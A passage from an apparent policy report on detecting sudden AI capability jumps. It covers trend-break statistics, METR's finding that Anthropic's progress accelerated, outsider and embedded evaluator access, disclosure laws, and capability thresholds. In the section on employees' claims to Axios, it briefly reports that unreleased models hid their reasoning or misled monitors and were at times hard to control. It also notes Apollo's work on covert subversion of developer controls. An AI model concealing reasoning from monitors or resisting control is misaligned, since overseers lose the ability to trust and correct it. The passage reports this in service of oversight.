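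Smaller changes of slope take much longer to detect. If the rate of progress doubled after the sixth model, the next model's expected score would fall outside the 95% range. If the rate rose by only 30%, and the developer kept checking each new model against the old line, the expected score would stay inside the range until the fourth new model, more than 14 months after the change. Checking several residuals together would detect the change sooner, because several models in a row scoring slightly above the line are less likely to be due to chance than one.

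This problem arose in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, put the model's gain at more than eight months of progress in two months, which is a surplus of more than six months in AI Impacts' terms. The blog also warned that Mythos might be an outlier, and that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later. If Anthropic had announced the same model three months later, the surplus would have been about half as large.

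In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the result. It might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic had been lagging on the index and had now caught up. Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power, which would fit with Mythos costing about five times as much to use. AI might be learning general skills that carry over to many agentic tasks, or it might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. If they are right, the next models should return to the old rate of progress, whereas the last two imply that the fast rate will continue, so results from later models can show which pair is right.

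With more models, an analyst can fit a line with one bend and compare it with a straight line. The bent line will always fit at least as well, since it has more freedom, so the comparison needs a penalty. Epoch's bent-line fits use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n · ln(RSS ÷ n) + k · ln(n)

n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals and k is the number of values the analyst fitted. The lower score wins. A bent line needs two extra values, the date of the bend and the second slope. With 13 models, it wins only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by at least a third.

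Even this penalty may be too small if the computer has tried every possible date for the bend, because some date will fit well by chance. To check, an analyst can generate thousands of artificial series with a constant slope and the usual scatter, fit the best bend to each, and count how often it is as sharp as the one in the real data.

Epoch AI also tested how well different curves predict the performance of models they were not fitted to. It fitted eight curves to the earliest models, measured their errors on models released in the following six months, then added one model and repeated the process. A curve that fits the noise in earlier results does badly on this test. Epoch ran the test on the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

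The first three measures had accelerated. The best fit for them used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models showed a single step up and also improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line worked best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed an acceleration.

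Epoch repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, because the choice of models can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If companies release models more often, a chart has more record-breaking points even if ability isn't growing faster. The main conclusions held in all four versions. They apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily.

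Epoch's April 2026 report describes a shift that began in 2024. An analyst can confidently fit two trend lines only after enough models have appeared on the second, and by then the developer has long since decided what to do with the first of those models.

### Progress in human working time

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than index points. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Second Thoughts explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range, from single steps lasting a few seconds to research problems that experts work on for eight hours. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

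P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It does not mean that a model works for that long or can reliably do everything a person could do in that time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling in task length reduces the odds of success by a third. When the curve is this flat, a small change in success rate produces a large change in horizon. If the model had succeeded on 55% of the five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with similar gains at other lengths, its horizon would have been about 40% longer, equal to three and a half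 months of progress at the growth rate METR first published. METR's upper limit for the model was more than 20 hours, which it attributed to having too little data.

The estimated rate of progress has changed too. METR reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and published new estimates as *Time Horizon 1.1*, which put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of computing budgets that it could no longer grow as fast.

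The choice of starting year can change whether a model appears ahead of the trend. If one model has a horizon of four hours, a developer would expect a 16-hour horizon after 262 days using the 131-day doubling time, or after 178 days using the 89-day doubling time. A model that reached 16 hours after 200 days would be about two months early by the first forecast and three weeks late by the second.

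METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's. A model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on 60% of the longest tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon on 69%. With 20 such tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 11 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish the models, even though one has twice the other's horizon.

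There is little other evidence on long tasks, so the trend became impossible to follow when a large jump would have been most worrying. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, and concludes that its horizon was probably longer than 40 hours. But a model with a 20-hour horizon and the same flat curve would complete at least two of three 40-hour tasks about 35% of the time.

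### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to judge trends from released models, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its unreleased ones as well. METR worked with the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its conclusions on 5 November. Its access included benchmark scores, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

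Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the finding that the company had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval for the index alone, and it also reflects disagreement within METR's team.

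Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Their scores come at the end of a period of only one year, where a few high scores can steepen the trend line most.

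The unreleased models changed the interpretation of the trend as well as the size of the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks that explanation fails once the internal models are included. If he is right, the company had the data needed to distinguish a step from a change of slope while outsiders could still reasonably disagree.

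Adding unreleased models can also distort a trend. Suppose a series normally dates models by their release, three months after training ends, but dates unreleased models by the end of training. The first year after the switch would then seem to contain 15 months of progress, so progress would appear 1.25 times as fast even if its real pace hadn't changed. To avoid this, analysts need to date all models by the same event.

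METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though with great uncertainty, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the additional speed, AI added 0.72 times the old rate and other causes added 0.18 times. Without AI, Anthropic would then have progressed at 1.18 times its old rate, and AI would have multiplied that rate by about 1.6.

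This distinction helps when comparing the result with Anthropic's earlier statements. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, though it was less confident of this than before because its tests were saturating. A total acceleration of 1.9 does not by itself contradict that. But METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

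In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity is different from the speed of the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for how it framed its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

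Both figures could be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI can make 12 times as fast, and the other half goes into things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The whole process then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54%, of the original time. The company would progress about 1.85 times as fast, even though its staff had answered the poll truthfully.

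### How solid is the estimate?

METR named three reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to factors other than AI in Anthropic's research progress, though this would affect its estimate of AI's share more than the measured growth in scores. Anthropic's index also consists mainly of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Epoch separately found that progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate with the other benchmarks, which makes this more plausible. METR therefore limits its claim to well-specified tasks. These still include many dangerous abilities, such as finding a flaw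 in software, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked.

Finally, Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR's main comparison period starts in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so it includes some of the slower progress that Epoch found in earlier models. Comparing only reasoning models would remove this problem but leave few models from before October 2025.

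If analysts chose October 2025 as the date of the bend after seeing the scores, they may have picked the month that made the contrast look sharpest, and a confidence interval that treats the date as fixed would be too narrow. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for some of this uncertainty, and its lower end still implies faster progress. Repeating the calculation with the bend several months earlier or later would be a better check.

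METR also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including that further automation of research could speed up progress again. It found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Epoch's public index puts Astra on the existing trend in September 2026, even though Anthropic's models were supposedly improving at nearly twice their earlier rate by then. This may be partly because Epoch's trend of 15 points a year already includes the speed-up from reasoning models. A company that has fallen behind can also improve faster than the leaders while it catches up, and METR's estimate includes models that Epoch could not test. OpenAI's losses on code also began to fall much faster in early 2026, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's acceleration is only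 an artefact of its index. However, OpenAI's released models stayed on Epoch's trend.

Outsiders can't resolve this from the published evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement of the evidence they can't see. METR is somewhat independent because it relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models.

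Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those are good reasons to withhold research methods, but they apply less to the index scores and training dates of past models, which reveal little about how Anthropic built them and would let others repeat the break test. McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress.

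## What outside observers can see before release

METR could include unreleased models when it studied Anthropic's rate of progress, but few outsiders get that much access. How early outsiders can detect a jump depends mainly on what the developer shows them, and the developer can usually also limit what they publish.

| Outsider | What they get before release | How late it is | Who can withhold it |
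|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Announcements, leaks and indirect signs such as chip purchases | Often months after training; test reports usually come on release day | The developer |
| Forecasters | The same information as the public | They can predict early, but can check a prediction only when results appear | The developer |
| Testers with an interface | A nearly finished model, sometimes earlier checkpoints | Days or weeks before release | The developer, by refusing access or restricting publication |
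| Government institutes | Early access under voluntary agreements | Before release, though publication may come after it | The developer, and the institute itself |
| Assessors inside the company | Checkpoints, training records, internal tests and some staff | During training or internal use, with public reports months later | The developer, by limiting access and redacting reports |

An outsider may warn the developer in time to act without the public hearing of it before release. Anthropic's launch report for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside institute that tests whether models deceive their developers, had advised against deploying an early version, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025). Anthropic said it had added safeguards and monitoring to the version it released.

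Government institutes can also publish late. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, but attacked it only after release. CAISI then found two previously unknown security flaws and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. A year later, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release but published its cyber results 25 days after the rollout began. An institute can still warn the developer or its own government privately before publishing.

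### Testing in days instead of weeks

Most outside testers send tasks to a model through an interface and receive its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some unnamed testers were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, with a usage cap too low for large evaluations.

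Both restrictions make rare abilities harder to detect. Suppose a connection allows 2,000 attempts a day and four organisations share it equally. In three days, each organisation can make 1,500 attempts, or 15 at each of 100 tasks. If the model fails a task all 15 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%. Three weeks would allow 105 attempts per task and bring that limit below 3%.

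Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so 40 would cost $2 million to $4 million before any testing began. Canal would also have to outbid the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company told him its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean testing it on other people's software.

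Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. He blamed this for the short deadlines and limited access. The terms of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much control a developer can keep. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and a guide to its own harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. METR disclosed these conditions, but readers can't tell whether the review changed the account.

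Giving outside testers more time just before release would still not let them test a model before the company deploys it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch.

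### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios published Mills's report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Its most alarming claims rest on these unnamed sources. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, they said both companies had models significantly more capable than anything available to the public, and that progress in reasoning had surprised researchers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Sources also described tests in which the models had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

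Both companies replied through spokespeople. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company confirmed or denied the sources' descriptions of the models in its reply.

The claim that unreleased models are stronger has independent support from METR, which found evidence for it in Anthropic's own scores. OpenAI's model also helped prove hundreds of mathematical results, which outsiders can check. There is much less public evidence for the claims about concealment and loss of control. Two dozen sources may also represent fewer than two dozen separate observations, because colleagues can all be describing the same test. The researchers' surprise is only weak evidence of a jump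 unless observers know what the researchers had expected.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

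| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | How has a model misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to redaction |
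| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Results on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about faults in training? | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own tools | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

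Apollo's questions are narrower than the table suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. It may later assess OpenAI's monitoring systems too, but the two organisations have not agreed on the scope.

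OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can use information it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal but not the information itself.

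Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will at least see the results on internal-only models.

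Critics say this falls well short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting unexpected test results that managers would prefer to keep quiet. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retreat from.

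OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not already approved. But the participants confirm the main criticism. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its own announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

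More important for detecting capability jumps, all four agreements cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors or understands them, not whether a model's abilities have exceeded a forecast. METR might notice an unexpected gain while it samples checkpoints, but finding one is not its task. Transluce might notice one in an internal-only model, but it could not publish the result.

The public reports will also arrive late. Transluce's pilot will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo's will take four months, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo gave no start date. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, they will grow about 2.6-fold in those four months. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish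 them.

### Why forecasts have to be on record

Even an assessor with full access can't tell from a score alone whether the result was a surprise. People who already know a result tend to remember having expected something close to it, so forecasters have to write down their forecast beforehand, as a range with a probability attached.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions about AI progress from panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. Knowing a forecaster's past errors helps outsiders interpret the next surprising result. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are sound, only about one result in ten should land above the range. The chance that at least four out of ten results do so is about 1.3%,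 assuming the results are independent. A forecaster whose ranges are exceeded that often is probably too cautious in general, so outsiders should adjust the next forecast upwards before they treat another high score as a warning.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are hard to compare without a shared forecast. METR's November estimate for Anthropic appeared much higher than the company's own August statement, but the two measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that a jump occurred between them. If Anthropic had published a forecast in August of its October index scores, METR could have reported how far the actual scores exceeded it.

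A developer that considers its forecasts too sensitive to publish can still register them without revealing them. It writes down the forecast, adds a long random string and runs the text through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code. It publishes only the code, then reveals the text after the model's release so that anyone can run the same program and confirm that the code matches. The random string prevents outsiders from finding the forecast by trying every likely number. The developer must also agree to reveal every forecast it registers, because otherwise it could register twenty and reveal only the most accurate.

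### Indirect signals

A large training run needs thousands of chips, so outsiders can sometimes estimate its size before anyone has tested the model:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Microsoft's recent base model trained on 16,000 chips for 38 days. If each chip could perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run averaged 40% of that speed, training took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The chip count and training time were public while post-training was still under way. For most companies, outsiders know only how many chips they bought, not how many they used to train a particular model. Outsiders also can't see improvements in training methods. Anyone tracking only Anthropic's chips would probably have missed its acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in computing power.

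The share of code written by AI is already so high at Anthropic that it has little room to rise, even if research speeds up greatly. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, said in May 2025 that Claude Code wrote over 70% of suggested code changes at the company, according to BNN Bloomberg. A year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its products and systems. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and both count easy changes along with hard ones. Spending on AI has no upper limit of this kind. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI output a day, and some more than $7,000. A sudden rise could mean that the models had become more useful, that prices had gone up, or that researchers were using AI wastefully.

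Staff statements may come before any published result, but they are often vague, and the speakers may be raising money or arguing for regulation. They are most useful when they describe a particular result and its date. A public claim that "progress is accelerating" gives outsiders a reason to ask for a test, but it can't replace the test.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. Microsoft's run would qualify under the assumptions above. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the EU AI Office a report on such a model's risks, normally before they put it on the market. These reports are not public, and the code does not generally require developers to submit one before internal deployment.

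California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, by default every three months. An official might therefore learn of a jump in an internal model up to three months after staff began using it, and the public might not learn of it at all. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Neither law requires developers to record a forecast or to announce that a model has exceeded one.

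## Thresholds and safety margins that trigger a decision

The people who must act on a warning usually have a release date to meet, so many developers have published rules that link test results to actions. Most of these rules rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Nine had set capability thresholds, nine had said when they would halt a deployment, and eight had said when they would halt development.

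### From a score to an action

A workable rule has a threshold, an alert level below it, a named person who decides, and a response fixed in advance. For example, a developer might decide that if any checkpoint scores above 158 on its cyber test, the head of security will suspend staff access the same day, and only a board committee can restore it. Without the alert level, the developer would learn of the danger only after the model had crossed the threshold. If the developer hadn't fixed the response, managers would choose one already knowing how much a delay would cost.

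METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the frontier, contains all four parts. The company sets its alert levels as scores on cheap benchmarks, well below the performance of human experts. When a model reaches one, a named team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and stricter measures take effect immediately. The company must then test fully for dangerous abilities at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Before training a leading model further, it must also write a safety case and have a third party approve it. The safety case is a structured argument that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a threshold before the necessary safeguards are in place.

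The template also sets a deadline. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate for the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can. Without a deadline, training could continue for as long as the investigation remained inconclusive.

OpenAI leaves more to judgement. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior employees. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a closer study. It then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. A high score is therefore only evidence that the model has crossed a threshold. This prevents a faulty test from stopping a release, but it also makes it easier for the company to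 explain away an inconvenient result.

### Three companies' rules

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before each major deployment, and at a checkpoint during training if forecasts justify it | Risk Reports every three to six months | Frequent early-warning tests, with a fuller assessment before a first release or after a large gain |
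| Internal use | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability, and for all development at Critical | A separate rule from November 2026 delays the use of new models to build their successors | Covers large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced AI research |
| Effect of a crossing | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | Anthropic assesses and publishes the risk; whether it pauses can depend on competitors | Assessment and safeguards at a lower level, before the model reaches a critical one |

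OpenAI's two levels are High, for abilities that significantly worsen existing dangers, and Critical, for those that create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also applies the framework to minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

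A precise threshold can still come too late. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the company took three months to confirm that pace, it would already have built about three more generations.

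OpenAI also applied an outdated framework to its first Critical model. The April 2025 text says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the 2025 version as the framework OpenAI had applied. Critical is the highest level in that version, so OpenAI has no higher threshold to mark a later jump in cyber ability. Under the EU's code of practice, which METR quotes, developers should define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached.

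Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are thresholds that describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. In its first framework, the company said that if a model reached the warning scores before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development or take further measures, such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind (2025) later described applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that revision, explains that these lower levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant.

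The timing in the table comes from CCM Design Engineer's *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a secondary summary of the previous version. DeepMind, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, covers internal use because large-scale internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research can also be risky.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to require particular safeguards at each threshold, much like the other two. Since February 2026 the company has relied more on Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. The second of two revisions in April lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

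### How large a safety margin has to be

The safety margin is the distance between the alert level and the threshold. To find how large it must be, consider the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alert level and the developer does nothing. Its models keep improving until the next test, while staff analyse the result, and while they build the safeguards. One of the new models may also turn out to be a single step above the trend. The safeguards will be ready in time only if

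safety margin ≥ growth rate × (test interval + analysis time + response time) + largest plausible single step

Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and the developer tests every three months, needs one month for analysis and takes two months to respond. These delays total six months, so the first part of the margin is 15 × 6 ÷ 12, or 7.5 points. If the largest plausible step is 4 points, adding it brings the whole margin to 11.5 points. The table applies this margin to an invented threshold of 170.

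| Situation | Growth before safeguards are ready | Safety margin | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 7.5 | 11.5 | 158.5 |
| 30 points a year | 15 | 19 | 151 |
| 30 points a year, monthly tests | 10 | 14 | 156 |
| 30 points a year, monthly tests, safeguards built in advance | 5 | 9 | 161 |

When the growth rate doubles, so does the first part of the margin. A model that scored 155 would have been safely below the alert level at the old rate, but it is four points above the alert level at the new rate. A developer that finds its progress has sped up should therefore recalculate its alert levels immediately instead of waiting for the next test. This is a practical concern because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

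The formula treats growth as continuous, but capability rises in steps, with each new model. At 15 points a year, a developer that finishes a model every four months gains about 5 points with each. A six-month period can include two new models, which add about 10 points instead of the 7.5 that the formula gives. It is safer to count the models that could appear before the safeguards are ready and add up their expected gains.

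The largest plausible step is the hardest part to estimate, because a developer has few past models to learn from and must also allow for gains from better tools that appear after the test. The estimate should come from tests of the dangerous ability itself, because a general index can hide a jump in one area, as Epoch's did with GPT-6 Astra.

A wide margin can leave the developer paying for safeguards it doesn't yet need, which may also get in the way of legitimate users. In the first row of the table, if no unusual step occurs, the safeguards will be ready about three to six months before the model reaches the threshold.

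### Acting on an alarm that may be false

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models have crossed the threshold. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer tests have crossed it, and that the test raises an alarm for 80% of those but also for 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 100 have crossed the threshold and the test catches 80 of them. It also raises 90 false alarms among the remaining 900. The share of alarms that are correct is

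80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

The result depends heavily on how likely a crossing was before the test.

| Chance of a crossing before the test | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Forecasts remain useful after testing has begun. If the trend suggests that the next model has an even chance of crossing the threshold, the developer should take an alarm from the tests much more seriously than if a crossing had seemed unlikely. It should also be less reassured if there is no alarm.

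An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. If p is the chance that the alarm is correct, L is the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of acting, then acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If p, the probability that the alarm is true, is 47%, acting is worthwhile when it would prevent harm worth more than about 2.1 times its cost. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $20 million, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $200 million of damage on average. The delay prevents an expected $94 million of damage, so it is worth the cost even though the alarm is more likely false than true.

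The developer can use the two weeks to test again. If a second test with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold rises to 88%. If the second test raises no alarm, the chance falls to 16%, which is still higher than the original 10%. These figures assume that the tests make independent errors. Two tests that share a harness and leaked answers will probably make the same errors, so the second should use new tasks and, ideally, different testers.

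The developer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm it might suspend internal access and postpone the release, both of which it can reverse within a day. It would need stronger evidence before deleting the model or rebuilding its training programme.

### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

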